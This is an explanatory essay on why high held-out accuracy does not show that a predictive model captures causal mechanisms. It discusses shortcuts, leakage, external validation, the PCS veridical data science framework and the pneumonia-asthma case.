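# Why high held-out accuracy does not show that a predictive model reasons correctly

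## What held-out accuracy measures and what it leaves open

A predictive model is a rule for using facts about a case to guess something unknown, such as whether a patient has a disease or where a planet will be next month. In machine learning, a computer finds the rule by fitting it to past cases. Held-out accuracy is how well the model predicts cases that its makers kept out of the fitting. Freiesleben and Zezulka (2025), in *The Benchmarking Epistemology*, trace the practice of judging models this way to the late 1980s, when the American defence research agency DARPA adopted it to check whether the artificial intelligence projects it funded were making progress. The practice has since spread to medicine, meteorology, sociology and structural biology.

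Deep models can reach high held-out accuracy through correlations that have nothing to do with the mechanism under study, according to *ISAAC* (2026), a paper on models that predict how drugs interact with their targets. The mechanism is the process in the world that produces the outcome and so determines what would happen if someone intervened. *ISAAC* warns against taking a high score as a sign that a model has captured the mechanism, as many people do, and observes that scientists in many fields still judge models mainly by held-out accuracy.

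### Training data, test data and the usual scores

Model builders start with cases that have known answers, called labels, such as "sick" or "healthy". They fit the model to some of these cases, the training data, and score it on the rest, the test data. They separate the two because a flexible model can match its training cases by fitting chance patterns in them, which statisticians call overfitting.

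Accuracy in the narrow sense is the share of test cases the model gets right. It misleads when one answer is rare. If one patient in a hundred is sick, a rule that calls everybody healthy is 99% accurate. *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022) lists this misuse of accuracy among the recurring faults of research that relies on machine learning.

Medical researchers therefore often prefer the AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *The Meaning and Use of the Area under a Receiver Operating Characteristic* (Hanley and McNeil, 1982) explains it as the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with a tie counting as half. In the paper's example, a reader rated 51 abnormal and 58 normal brain scans on a scale from "definitely normal" to "definitely abnormal". Pairing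 each abnormal scan with each normal one gives 2,958 pairs. The reader rated the abnormal scan higher in 2,642 of them, counting ties as half, for an AUROC of 0.893. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Collins, Dhiman and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)*, show how misleading a model's score on its own training data can be. They built models to predict death after injury from four real predictors and ten columns of noise. With small samples, the AUROC on the training data ranged from 0.7 to just under 1, while a model fitted to all 20,207 patients had an AUROC of 0.815.

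When data are scarce, cross-validation makes better use of them than a single split. The analyst divides the cases into, say, ten groups, fits the model on nine, tests it on the tenth, and repeats until each group has served once as the test. The score is the average of the ten results. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021) proved in *Cross-validation* that, for ordinary linear regression, this score estimates the average error of models fitted to other training sets from the same population, and only weakly tracks the error of the particular model being evaluated. The usual margins of error are also too narrow. In one simulation with 90 cases and 1,000 features, intervals that should have missed the true error 10% of the time missed it 31% of the time.

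### An average over one distribution

All these scores share a structure, and a little notation makes it visible. Write $h$ for the prediction function, $X$ for the inputs and $Y$ for the true answer. Let $P$ be the distribution of cases: how often each combination of inputs and answer turns up. A loss function $\ell$ puts a price on each mistake. The quantity of interest is the expected loss

$$R_P(h) = \mathbb{E}_{(X,Y)\sim P}\,[\ell(h(X),Y)],$$

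and the test set of $n$ cases supplies an estimate of it:

$$\hat R(h) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ell(h(x_i),y_i).$$

If each mistake counts as 1 and each correct answer as 0, the expected loss is the error rate, and accuracy is one minus the error rate. (AUROC averages over pairs of cases but depends on $P$ in the same way.) Freiesleben and Zezulka give three conditions that together justify inferring the expected loss from the estimate. The test cases must be independent of the model, they must be drawn independently from the same distribution, and there must be enough of them. With 1,000 test cases and a true accuracy of 95%, the standard error is about 0.7 percentage points, which is small enough for most purposes.

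Held-out accuracy is an average over the distribution $P$, so inputs that are rare under $P$ hardly affect it. If two functions agree everywhere except on a set of inputs $A$ that turns up once in a thousand cases, their error rates under $P$ can differ by at most 0.001, however badly one of them does on $A$. A test set of 1,000 cases has a 37% chance of containing no member of $A$. Where $A$ is common, the same two functions may perform very differently. Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) make the general point in *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* that, to do well on the test set, a model needs a function that is approximately right on the region where most of the probability lies.

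They illustrate it with a toy problem. A small neural network learned to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. In the training pictures the stars always sat at the top right or bottom left, and the moons at the top left or bottom right. On new pictures with the same layout the network did very well. When the experimenters moved the shapes around, it fell to random guessing, because it had fitted the position and ignored the shape. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all separate the original pictures, so no test on pictures of that kind can show which of them a network uses. (Machine-learning researchers call the general situation, in which equal test scores hide different behaviour elsewhere, underspecification.)

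### Three claims

People rest three claims on a high score, and they need different evidence.

One claim is that the model predicts well here, meaning that it will do about as well on further cases from the same source. The score estimates this, and the estimate is sound where the three conditions hold. Yu and Kumbier, in *Veridical data science* (2020), use prediction as a "reality check" on a model, with good reason, since we can learn little about the world from a model that fails on fresh cases from its own source.

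Another claim is that the model predicts well at other hospitals, in later years or on other instruments. This claim concerns $R_Q(h)$ for some other distribution $Q$, which does not appear in the formula for $R_P(h)$. When researchers rebuilt the test set of ImageNet, a famous collection of labelled photographs, by copying the original procedure, models did about 11% to 14% worse on it, but Freiesleben and Zezulka stress that the ranking of the models stayed the same. A score from one source can therefore carry information about performance on another, but how much depends on what changed between them.

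The strongest claim is that the model tracks the mechanism. In the cases from medicine, biology and physics, a model reasons correctly when its output depends on the features that would still matter if conditions changed or someone intervened. This claim is about which deliberate changes to the input would change the output, and it does not require the model to think as a person does.

A model can predict well in new domains without tracking the mechanism that produces the outcome. In *Predictors from causal features do not generalize better to new domains*, Nastl and Hardt (2024) took 16 prediction tasks from health, employment, education, social benefits and politics, and selected the features in each that causally influence the outcome. Models trained on only those features did not generalize better to new domains than models trained on all available features. A feature with no causal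 role can correlate with the outcome in almost every domain, and a model that uses it will predict well across them. The model will still be wrong about what would happen if someone changed that feature.

### The scanner mark

Suppose a hospital has scans of 1,000 patients, 500 of whom are sick. One of its scanners prints a small mark in the corner of some images, and this mark appears on 95% of the sick patients' scans and 5% of the healthy patients' scans. A rule that uses only the mark, labeling a patient sick if it is present, correctly classifies 475 patients in each group, or 950 in all. A rule based on signs of disease in the tissue, which are sometimes faint, correctly classifies 450 in each group, or 900 in all.

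Suppose a second hospital also has 500 sick patients in 1,000, but the mark is unrelated to disease and appears on half the images in each group. The mark rule correctly classifies 250 of the sick patients and 250 of the healthy ones. The signs of disease look the same as at the first hospital.

| | First hospital | Second hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Rule that reads the mark | 95% | 50% |
| Rule that reads the disease | 90% | 90% |

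Anyone who chooses by held-out accuracy at the first hospital picks the mark rule. Its five-point lead on 1,000 patients is far larger than chance would usually produce, and testing ten times as many patients would only make the wrong choice more certain. AUROC also favors the mark rule, at 0.95 compared with 0.90 for the disease rule.

Giving a learning algorithm both pieces of information in the hope that it will balance them does not help either. Suppose the two rules make their mistakes independently among the sick and among the healthy. Among patients who have the mark but no visible sign of disease, about 47 are sick and 23 healthy, so the best guess is "sick". Among those with visible signs but no mark, about 23 are sick and 47 healthy, so the best guess is "healthy". The most accurate classifier for the first hospital, which is what the algorithm was asked to find, therefore follows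 the mark in every case and ignores the tissue.

Interventions can distinguish the rules without a second hospital. If a technician crops the mark out of a sick patient's image, the mark rule's output changes to "healthy", though the patient is still sick. If a doctor cures the patient and scans them again on the same machine, the mark rule still outputs "sick".

Real data sets contain such marks. Verma (2026), in *What Does 99% Accuracy Measure?*, examined a popular collection of real and fake news articles in which all the real ones came from a single news agency. The agency's name appeared in 99.2% of the real articles and 0.04% of the fake ones. When Verma deleted the name, along with topic labels and duplicate articles, a simple word-counting model's F1, a measure that penalises both missed fakes and false alarms, fell only from 0.994 to 0.981, because the model could still rely on the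 agency's house style, which was spread over thousands of words. The models trained on the news articles reached an AUROC of only 0.54 to 0.57 on a separate collection of short political claims. A larger neural network scored higher than the simple model on the original collection but lost more than twice as much of its ranking performance when the topics changed.

### Confounders, shortcuts, leakage and external validation

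A mark could appear on 95% of the sick if half the patients came from a specialist clinic, where nearly everyone is ill and the scanner prints a mark, and the other half came from a screening service with few sick people and a scanner that doesn't. The clinic is then a confounder, a third factor tied to both the input and the outcome, which makes them occur together without one causing the other.

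The mark is a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the data at hand but is not what the model's makers meant it to detect. Researchers have not settled on a single formal definition, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out. *Shortcut Learning in Feature-Based Algorithm Selection* (2026) divides the input into a core part and a spurious part. During training, the spurious part carries information about the answer that the core part lacks, but in deployment it carries none. The mark at the two hospitals fits this definition. Bellamy, Hernán and Beam (2022), in *A structural characterization of shortcut features for prediction*, use causal diagrams instead, with a hospital watermark on chest X-rays as their example. They define a shortcut as a feature whose causal connection to the outcome does not persist from the training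 setting to the settings of use. The connection may run through a common cause, as with the clinic, or the disease may itself lead to the feature by determining where the patient goes for a scan. Whether a feature is a shortcut therefore depends on where people intend to use the model. You cannot tell from the training data alone, because you also need to know how the images were produced.

Leakage is information that reaches the model in training or testing but would not be available in real use, and it inflates the model's score. If a technician stamped a mark on each image after a doctor had made the diagnosis, the mark would be a leak, because a new patient's image would arrive without it. Having copies of the same patient's scan in both the training and test data is another kind of leakage. Kapoor and Narayanan (2023), in *Leakage and the reproducibility crisis in machine-learning-based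 science*, found reports of leakage in 17 fields, affecting 294 papers. For the paper's preprint, they also re-examined 12 studies that predict civil war. The four that contained errors were exactly the four that had claimed complex models beat logistic regression, and that advantage almost disappeared when the errors were corrected.

External validation means testing a model on data from a different place, time or instrument than its training data. Testing on the second hospital's data is external validation, and it immediately exposes the mark rule. A random split of the first hospital's data does not count, even though no patient appears in both parts, and Collins and colleagues object to calling the parts "independent". In a review of models for kidney injury in intensive care, *Artificial intelligence models for predicting acute kidney injury*, only a third of the studies had tested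 their models on outside data. Where a comparison was possible, the AUROC was often nearly 0.05 to 0.1 lower on the outside data.

A good external score is better evidence than a good internal one, but it supports only the claim that the model predicts well in the places tested. If the second hospital had owned the same scanners and divided its patients between them in the same way, the mark rule would have scored 95% there too. *Can Out-of-Distribution Evaluations Uncover Reliance on Shortcuts?* (2025) found the same weakness in tests of models that answer questions about a text. In some cases, performance on outside data sets was largely independent of how much the models relied on known shortcuts. The direct test is to collect cases in which a particular shortcut cannot work, such as healthy patients with the mark and sick patients without it, but someone has to suspect the mark first.

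## The veridical data science argument: prediction as a reality check

Statisticians disagreed about what a good prediction proves long before deep learning. Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, took the bolder position that predictive accuracy measures how well a model imitates nature. He described nature as a box that turns inputs $x$ into responses $y$, and a model as a second box built to imitate it. The closer the two boxes' outputs are for the same input, the better the imitation. Breiman was criticizing 98% of statisticians, by his estimate, for assuming an equation for the inside of nature's box, fitting it, and drawing conclusions from its coefficients, often without checking how well it predicted.

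One of Breiman's examples uses data on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died. Predicting survival for everyone gives an error rate of 20.6%. Logistic regression, a standard model for yes-or-no outcomes, had an error rate of 17.4%, and judging by its coefficients, the important variables were 7 and 11 of the 19 recorded. When Breiman ran the regression on those two alone, the error rose to 22.9%, worse than predicting survival for everyone. A random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees grown on random resamples of the data, had an error rate of only 12.3%. Its most important variables were 12 and 17, and using either one alone gave an error rate of 14.3%. Breiman concluded that higher predictive accuracy goes with more reliable information about the underlying mechanism.

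The forest found the variables that carry the information about who dies, and "mechanism" is too strong a word for that. Variables 12 and 17 are highly correlated, and using both predicted no better than using one. We can't tell from the error rates whether either variable causes death, or whether a treatment that changed it would save anyone. Critics of the paper have made similar points. Judea Pearl (2020), in *Causally Colored Reflections on Leo Breiman's "Statistical Modeling"*, read Breiman as trying to distinguish models that describe data from models of the process that generates them, and was unhappy with the emphasis on prediction. The statistician Robert Kass, looking back after 20 years in *The Two Cultures*, objected that Breiman had put prediction ahead of explanation, and so had mistaken one part of science for the whole.

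Freedman (1991) had already taken a more guarded position in *Statistical Models and Shoe Leather*. He reviewed the use of regression to argue for causes in social science, starting with an 1899 paper on pauperism, and took a rather negative view of the results. His example of success was John Snow's work on cholera. He concluded that statistical technique can seldom replace good design, relevant data and the testing of predictions against reality. For Freedman, then, a model's conclusions are unreliable if nobody has tested its predictions. This makes testing necessary but doesn't imply that a good result is sufficient, so one can accept Freedman's claim and still reject Breiman's.

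### Accurate models too unstable to interpret

Bin Yu, a statistician at Berkeley, where Breiman had taught, encountered the gap between the two claims in her work on brain imaging. *Stability* (Yu, 2013) describes experiments in which three people watched film clips inside a scanner. Her collaborators in a Berkeley neuroscience laboratory wanted to use some 26,000 features of the moving image to predict the signal from each cube of visual cortex about a millimeter across. They fitted a separate model for each cube with the lasso, a form of regression that gives most features a weight of zero, and used cross-validation to decide how many features to keep.

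The models predicted the brain's response to new film well. The group even used them to reconstruct films from brain signals, work that *Time* magazine listed among the best inventions of 2011. But the neuroscientists also wanted to know which features drive each part of the cortex, and the selected features were too unstable to show this. Yu argues that the experimenters, who had collected two hours of data, could as easily have collected ten minutes more or less, and that a scientific conclusion shouldn't depend on that difference.

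Yu and a colleague therefore added a second criterion to cross-validation, which favored models whose estimates changed little from one part of the data to another. *Stability* reports that, across more than 2,000 cubes, the new procedure cut the number of features by 60% and lowered predictive performance by 1.3%. More than half the features in the original models were nearly irrelevant to their accuracy, so the researchers could hardly have used accuracy to determine which features belonged there.

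### Predictability, computability and stability

Yu and Kumbier turned this experience into a general framework they call veridical, or truthful, data science. It rests on three principles, predictability, computability and stability (PCS), and covers the whole analysis, from framing the question and collecting data to cleaning, modeling and interpretation.

Predictability means checking a result against observed data, usually by seeing whether the model predicts cases it was not fitted to. At a minimum, the analyst holds back some cases collected at the same time and under the same conditions as the rest. Yu and Kumbier say that this addresses internal validity, the strength of a relationship in a given sample. External validation tests whether a result carries over to other conditions. Yu and Kumbier also allow reality checks that involve no forecast, such as asking whether a model recovers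 something scientists already know. Yu and Rebecca Barter widened the idea further in their 2024 textbook. Rewolinski and Yu (2025) explain in *PCS Workflow for Veridical Data Science in the Age of AI* that the reality check now extends to work such as clustering, which has no label to predict, so the analyst must use held-out data or expert knowledge in other ways.

Computability concerns whether an analyst can carry out the analysis with the computers and time available. This limits what the analysis can discover. Among 100 genes there are 161,700 groups of three and about 3.9 million groups of four, so a biologist looking for genes that act together soon has to restrict the search. Yu and Kumbier ask the analyst to record and justify the restriction. They also use computing power to simulate data with known properties and see how a method behaves on them.

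Stability is the degree to which a result stays the same under reasonable changes, called perturbations, to the data, the processing and the model. An ordinary margin of error covers only one perturbation, drawing another sample from the same source. PCS also covers the choices people make. Yu (2020), in *Stability Expanded, in Reality*, describes these judgment calls as the elephant in the room and gives the example of a 2010 economics article, "Growth in a Time of Debt", which concluded that public debt is bad for growth. Politicians in Europe and the United States used the article to argue for austerity. Other economists later overturned its conclusion by restoring a few omitted data points from New Zealand and correcting coding errors. A margin of error computed from the original spreadsheet would not have revealed either problem.

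The textbook's closing chapter, *Conclusion*, claims only that predictable and stable results, backed by knowledge of the subject, provide evidence about whether a conclusion is trustworthy.

### How PCS inference works

Yu and Kumbier turn the principles into a four-step procedure. Suppose a team has medical images and wants to know which region reveals a disease.

The team first formulates the problem. It chooses the outcome $y$ to predict, a collection $\Lambda$ of models or algorithms to try, and a loss function $\ell$. Each $\lambda$ in $\Lambda$ yields a prediction function $h^{(\lambda)}$. The team also chooses a collection $\mathcal{D}$ of perturbed versions of the data, such as random resamples or copies cleaned in different ways. Finally, it defines the target $T(D,\lambda)$, the result it wants to interpret, computed from data set $D$ with model $\lambda$. Here the target might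 be the region of the image that most affects the model's output.

Next comes prediction screening. The team sets a threshold $\tau$ and keeps only the models whose error falls below it:

$$\Lambda^{*}=\{\lambda\in\Lambda:\ \ell(h^{(\lambda)},x,y)<\tau\}.$$

The team can take the threshold from an accepted standard in the field, keep the best few models, or keep all the models close to the best.

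In the third step the team computes the target for every surviving model on every perturbed data set, which gives the collection

$$\{T(D,\lambda):\ D\in\mathcal{D},\ \lambda\in\Lambda^{*}\}.$$

Then it reports how much the target varies. For a single number, the report might give the 10th and 90th percentiles, which Yu and Kumbier call a perturbation interval. For a choice of features or regions, it might give the share of runs that selected each one.

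Suppose the team tries five models with error rates of 8%, 9%, 10%, 22% and 30%, and sets $\tau$ at 12%. The first three models pass. With 100 resamples each, they produce 300 estimates of which region matters. The team has a stable result to interpret if 290 of the estimates are the same region, but not if they are scattered over a dozen regions, however accurate the three models are.

This procedure uses prediction as a filter. The model with an 8% error rate gets no more weight in the pooled answers than the one with 10%, and even a very accurate model must go through the later steps. (Yu and Kumbier do let analysts rank results by accuracy when they report each model separately.) In Breiman's view, by contrast, every gain in accuracy is a gain in knowledge of nature.

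The same method can test a hypothesis. The analyst generates artificial data in which the hypothesis holds, runs the procedure on both that and the real data, and checks whether the results differ. Yu and Kumbier tried PCS inference on six kinds of simulated data, each with 250 observations, where they knew which features mattered. It compared favorably with two established methods at finding them without including false ones, even in simulations that violated the standard assumptions. However, all six were variations on a linear model, a much simpler setting than medical images.

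### The argument in steps

Yu and Kumbier connect the procedure to causes by stating that causality implies predictability and stability over many experimental conditions, "but not vice versa". Their argument is roughly as follows.

1. If a finding reflects a real cause, it will help to predict the outcome and will hold up across many experimental conditions.
2. So a finding that comes from a model that predicts badly, or that changes with reasonable choices in the analysis, is poor evidence about causes.
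3. A finding can be predictive and stable without reflecting a cause.
4. So a finding that passes both checks is a good candidate for an experiment, and the experiment has to settle whether it is causal.

Step 1 needs care because a real cause with a small effect may add almost nothing to a prediction. If chance or unmeasured factors dominate the outcome, even the correct model will predict poorly, and a threshold borrowed from an easier problem would reject it. Step 2 therefore justifies withholding judgment about a finding that fails, but not calling it false.

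Nothing in the filter specifically selects for causal features, either. Nastl and Hardt found that models restricted to causal features generalized no better than models that used every feature, so there is little reason to expect that the models below $\tau$ will be the ones built on causal features. Yu and Kumbier don't claim otherwise. They write that predictability and stability do not replace physical experiments, and they offer PCS as a way to choose which experiments to run. They hope that such experiments will succeed more often, and they cite iterative random forests, a method for finding genes that act together, as support. Experiments in the literature had already verified 80% of the method's pairwise findings.

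### Nineteen ways to clean one data set

The case for stability depends on the claim that reasonable choices by competent people can change results enough to matter. Rewolinski and Yu tested this claim on data cleaning, a stage of analysis that few papers describe in any detail.

They used records of more than 43,000 children with head injuries, collected in 25 American emergency departments. Doctors can find a serious brain injury with a CT scan, but the radiation can cause cancer. One recent estimate is one cancer for every 313 head scans in children. The physicians who collected the data wanted a simple rule for identifying children who could safely go without a scan.

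Like most hospital records, these were messy. Some entries were blank because a question didn't apply, others because busy emergency room staff hadn't filled them in. Some children's total scores on a standard coma scale didn't equal the sum of the three parts. In spring 2025, Yu gave the data to a graduate class at Berkeley. Every student got the same documentation, and a pediatric emergency doctor advised the class. Of the 57 students, 19 allowed the researchers to use their cleaned versions. Some of the 19 had kept fewer than a fifth of the variables, and others had dropped nearly a third of the children.

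Rewolinski and Yu then applied one published decision rule to all 19 versions, since every student had kept the variables it uses. The rule recommends a scan if a child shows an altered mental state or certain signs of skull fracture. Its false negative rate, which measures how often it misses a serious injury, ranged from 0.05% to 0.38%. The rule was the same each time, so this more than sevenfold spread came entirely from the cleaning.

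For comparison, the researchers also scored the rule on 100 random resamples of each student's data, to measure the variation that an ordinary margin of error describes. The rates varied more between students than between the resamples of any one student, partly because a few students' rates were far from the rest. In a second experiment, they fitted a new logistic regression to each student's data and scored it on held-out cases. For 14 of the 19 data sets, the middle half of the students' false negative rates spanned a wider range than the middle half of the resampled rates.

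The 19 were students and volunteers, and experienced analysts might have agreed more closely. Still, sloppy modeling can't explain the first experiment's result, because the rule's measured performance changed even though nobody refitted it. A standard error like the one given for a test set of 1,000 cases treats those cases as fixed, so it doesn't account for the 19 people's disagreement about what the cases were, even though they all worked from the same raw records.

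### Prediction intervals and their coverage

*PCS-UQ* (Agarwal, Xiao and colleagues, 2025) also uses the PCS framework to put an interval around each prediction, such as a range for the price of a house. These intervals are easy to check, because if they are designed for 90% coverage, about 90% of the true answers should fall inside them.

The method first fits several candidate algorithms and keeps those that predict best on validation data. It then draws 1,000 random resamples of the data and refits the surviving algorithms on each. For any one case, the refitted models give a spread of predictions, with a median $m$, a 5th percentile $q_{\text{low}}$ and a 95th percentile $q_{\text{high}}$. That spread is usually the wrong width, so the method stretches it around the median by a factor $\gamma$:

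$$[\,m-\gamma(m-q_{\text{low}}),\ \ m+\gamma(q_{\text{high}}-m)\,].$$

The method sets $\gamma$ so that the intervals cover 90% of the known answers, predicting each case only with models whose resample left it out. If the median prediction for a house is \$300,000, the percentiles are \$280,000 and \$330,000, and $\gamma$ is 1.5, the interval runs from \$270,000 to \$345,000. Because the method multiplies the spread, it widens the intervals most where the refitted models disagree most. When the researchers instead added the same amount to every interval in a set of Miami house prices, coverage fell short for houses larger than 2,850 square feet.

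Agarwal and colleagues compared PCS-UQ with three versions of conformal prediction, an established family of techniques that puts intervals around any model's predictions and guarantees their average coverage. On 17 public data sets, with between 768 and 53,940 cases, all four methods reached 90% coverage on every set. The PCS-UQ intervals were about 5% to 20% shorter on average, depending on the conformal method used for comparison. The methods differed more in their coverage within subgroups, such as large houses. PCS-UQ consistently met the target there, while two of the conformal methods fell short in some groups and the third met it with wider intervals. However, PCS-UQ needs more computing time. On one collection of 60,000 photographs, the full method took 350 minutes and the conformal methods took two, although faster approximations of PCS-UQ took only three or four.

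These are good results for a narrower version of PCS than the one Yu and Kumbier described. The researchers chose data sets with no missing values and left the uncertainty from data cleaning for later work. They also kept only the best algorithm in each case, because that gave the shortest intervals in their pilot tests, so the intervals don't reflect how predictions differ between kinds of model. They prove the theoretical guarantee for a slightly modified version of the method. It requires the new cases to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that shuffling them together would make no statistical difference. Patients from a hospital with a different scanner don't meet that condition.

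### Who chooses the perturbations?

An analyst who wants a stable result can get one by trying only perturbations that won't change it. Yu and Kumbier acknowledge that the choice of perturbations is subjective, but reply that conventional statistics has the same problem less visibly. A textbook confidence interval depends on the assumption that some probability model produced the data. Without randomization, that model is also a human choice, and analysts often make little effort to defend it. Under PCS, analysts are expected to document each perturbation, with their reasons and code, so that other researchers can dispute it.

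I find the comparison fair, but it only puts the two approaches on an equal footing.

A documented choice can still be a bad one, and Yu and Kumbier concede that a perturbation interval is only as reliable as the set of perturbations behind it. Researchers also disagree about how wide that set should be. *Pinpointing Pivot Points* (2026) groups PCS with multiverse analysis, in which analysts run every plausible combination of choices, and cites recent work suggesting that a few theoretically well-grounded models are often more informative than a very large multiverse.

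If open criticism is the safeguard, it matters whether outsiders have supplied any. Yu and Kumbier asked in 2020 for vetting "especially by other researchers". Five years later, Rewolinski and Yu wrote that the framework's successes were still mostly biomedical, because of the Yu group's close collaborations in that field. Other teams have adopted the framework. *VDSAgents* (2025) describes an automated data analysis system in which one AI agent criticizes the others' work by PCS criteria, and *Reproducible workflow for online AI in digital health* (2025) groups its recommended practices under the three principles. But adopting the framework does not test it, and the head-injury study, the simulations and the interval comparisons all come from Yu and her collaborators. A stronger test would have independent teams, some using PCS and some not, analyze questions that experiments have since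 settled, and would compare how often each group was right.

Outside researchers have produced more evidence that the problem exists than that the remedy works. Agarwal and colleagues cite an experiment in which teams of social scientists given the same data and question reached opposite conclusions.

### A shared confounder is stable

A more serious problem is that the scanner mark's link to the disease would pass PCS as a predictive and stable finding. In resamples of the first hospital's 1,000 patients, the mark will still appear on about 95% of the sick patients' images, give or take two percentage points. If the two rules make their mistakes independently, the rule based on the tissue will be more accurate than the rule based on the mark in fewer than one resample in 10,000. Changing the algorithm doesn't help either, because the most accurate classifier for that hospital relies on the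 mark.

The filter can even remove the better rule. The mark rule has an error rate of 5% and the tissue rule 10%, so a threshold of 8%, or a policy of keeping only the most accurate model, keeps the mark rule and discards the tissue rule. A threshold of 15% keeps both, and PCS can then check whether a target quantity is stable across them. Suppose the target is the share of marked images whose diagnosis changes when someone erases the mark. It is 100% for the mark rule and 0% for the tissue rule, which makes it very unstable. But the candidates will include a rule that ignores the mark only if someone thought to build one.

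Stability helps here only if some perturbation breaks the link between the mark and the disease. Using data from the second hospital or cropping the images would break it. If all 500 marked images came from the specialist clinic, the team could also evaluate the rules on clinic patients alone. This is a stratified evaluation, which measures performance separately within groups that share a suspected confounder. The choice of metric would still matter, because the mark rule calls all 500 clinic patients sick and 475 of them are, so its accuracy is still 95%. Its AUROC falls to 0.5 because it gives every patient the same score.

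PCS allows all of these perturbations. In a 2020 comment on an article by the statistician Bradley Efron, Yu and Barter argue that the split between training and test data should represent how people will use the algorithm, and needn't be random. Rewolinski and Yu list replacing one country's biobank with another's as a suitable perturbation. Yu and Kumbier also point to work that looks for causes in relationships that stay the same across experimental interventions, which is a far more demanding kind of stability than staying the same under resampling. But the analyst can't learn from the framework that the scanner is the thing to vary.

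### Prediction or accommodation?

Yu and Kumbier trace the authority of prediction to the philosopher Karl Popper, who held that a scientific theory must be open to refutation. Philosophers in this tradition say that a theory accommodates a fact if someone built the theory to fit it, and predicts the fact otherwise. Many of them hold that successful predictions support a theory more strongly than accommodated facts do. Correct answers on held-out cases look like predictions in this sense, since the model was not trained on those cases.

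Pizzochero and Ratti (2026), in *Do Machine Learning Models Predict?*, argue that most correct answers on held-out data are accommodations rather than predictions. They hold that training selects a model for its fit to patterns, and that individual cases matter only because they carry those patterns. A new image from the same hospital carries the same patterns as the training images, including those produced by that hospital's equipment, so a correct answer on it is an accommodation. An image from elsewhere shares only some of the patterns, so a correct answer on it falls between accommodation and prediction.

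They illustrate this with a neural network trained to recognize breast cancer that had spread to the lymph nodes, using tissue slides from one Dutch hospital. Its AUROC was 0.98 on held-out slides from that hospital and 0.94 on 34,904 image patches from a second hospital, which prepared and stained its slides differently. Pizzochero and Ratti put more weight on the second result, because a model that relied on the first hospital's way of preparing slides would have done just as well on the first test.

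One can dispute the label, because a test on data from the same source regularly refutes models that have memorized their training cases, and so remains a real check on overfitting. But it matters more which errors a test could have exposed, and on that question Pizzochero and Ratti agree with the objection about the scanner mark.

Their own second hospital may have been a fairly easy test. They measured how far each new image lay from the most similar training images in the network's internal representation, on a scale from 0 to 1. For correctly classified images, the median distance was between 0.10 and 0.19 at the second hospital and between 0.10 and 0.18 at the first, depending on how many of those training images they counted. By this measure, the second hospital's slides were almost as similar to the training images as the first's were. Pizzochero and Ratti interpret the features that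 the hospitals share as features of the cancer itself. That is plausible, but any other feature that accompanied cancer at both hospitals would have carried over just as well.

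## Pneumonia deaths: a model that scored asthma as protective

Some misleading patterns hold at nearly every hospital, because doctors nearly everywhere treat similar patients the same way. The best-known example comes from a mid-1990s project on pneumonia, which then caused more than 900,000 hospital admissions a year in the United States. The researchers wanted to predict which patients were likely to die, so that doctors could admit them and treat the others at home, which is cheaper and usually more comfortable.

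*An evaluation of machine-learning methods for predicting pneumonia mortality* (Cooper, Aliferis and colleagues, 1997) compared eight models on the records of 14,199 adults with pneumonia from 78 hospitals in 23 states. Each record listed 46 facts from the start of the hospital stay, such as age, temperature, blood test results and whether the patient had asthma. About 11% of the patients died. The models included a neural network, a set of if-then rules and a logistic regression. The researchers fitted them to 9,847 patients chosen at random and tested them on the other 4,352.

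The researchers replaced the AUROC with a measure closer to the decision. They selected the patients each model rated most likely to survive and counted how many of them had died. When they selected about 30% of the patients, fewer than 1.5% of those selected had died, whichever model they used. By this test all eight models were good, and their error rates were within one percentage point of each other across the range the researchers examined.

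*Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) describes an error that the test had missed. On one of the project's data sets, the rule-learning system learned that pneumonia patients with asthma are less likely to die than other pneumonia patients. Asthma in fact makes pneumonia more dangerous, but the pattern in the records was real. Hospitals usually sent patients with asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that they died less often than the average patient. A hospital that used the model to decide which patients to send home would have counted asthma as a reason to discharge them.

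The team assumed that the neural network, trained on the same data, had also learned that asthma lowers risk. They knew several ways to fix this, such as retraining the network without the asthma patients. But they worried about what else it had learned, because nobody could read the network to find out. For example, pregnant women might also have received aggressive treatment, leading the network to rate pregnancy as protective. They chose logistic regression instead, although its AUROC on one data set was 0.77 and the network's was 0.86. The logistic regression had also learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could correct that by changing a single coefficient.

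The intensive care explanation is plausible, though Caruana and colleagues give no figures for it, and the 46 recorded facts don't include treatment. Patients with asthma may also seek help sooner when they have trouble breathing. Either explanation would account for the low death rate without asthma being protective.

### One curve per feature

Caruana and colleagues returned to the 14,199 patients two decades later with a generalized additive model, and used the same training and test patients as the 1997 study. If $p$ is the patient's probability of dying, the model has the form

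$$\log\frac{p}{1-p}=\beta_0+\sum_j f_j(x_j).$$

Each feature $x_j$ has its own function $f_j$, fitted to the data, which can be plotted as a curve. The height of the curve at a patient's value is the number of points the feature adds to or subtracts from the risk score. An average patient has a risk of about 10%, or a total score of about −2.2. One more point raises the risk to about 23%, and a fever above 41.5°C adds at least that much. A fuller version of the model also includes a few pairs of features, such as age and cancer, and shows each pair as a colored map.

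| Model | AUROC on the test patients |
|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 |
| Random forest | 0.846 |
| LogitBoost (a sum of many small models) | 0.849 |
| Additive model | 0.854 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.858 |

So readability did not reduce performance here. The additive models scored slightly higher than the others and matched the best of the 1990s neural networks, according to *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a talk at the American Association for the Advancement of Science.

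The asthma fault was immediately visible because asthma had its own graph. An expert can delete the graph, which makes asthma neutral, or redraw it so that asthma raises the predicted risk. Caruana and colleagues don't report an AUROC for the edited model. It would probably be slightly lower, because the test patients with asthma did die less often than the others. If so, anyone who chose between the two versions by held-out accuracy would choose the faulty one.

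An editor also can't tell from the records how high to draw the new curve, because they include no patients with asthma who stayed at home. Deleting the asthma column and refitting the model is no safer, since other recorded features, such as wheezing and chronic lung disease, could take over part of the asthma effect. Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing a correlated feature changes the curves.

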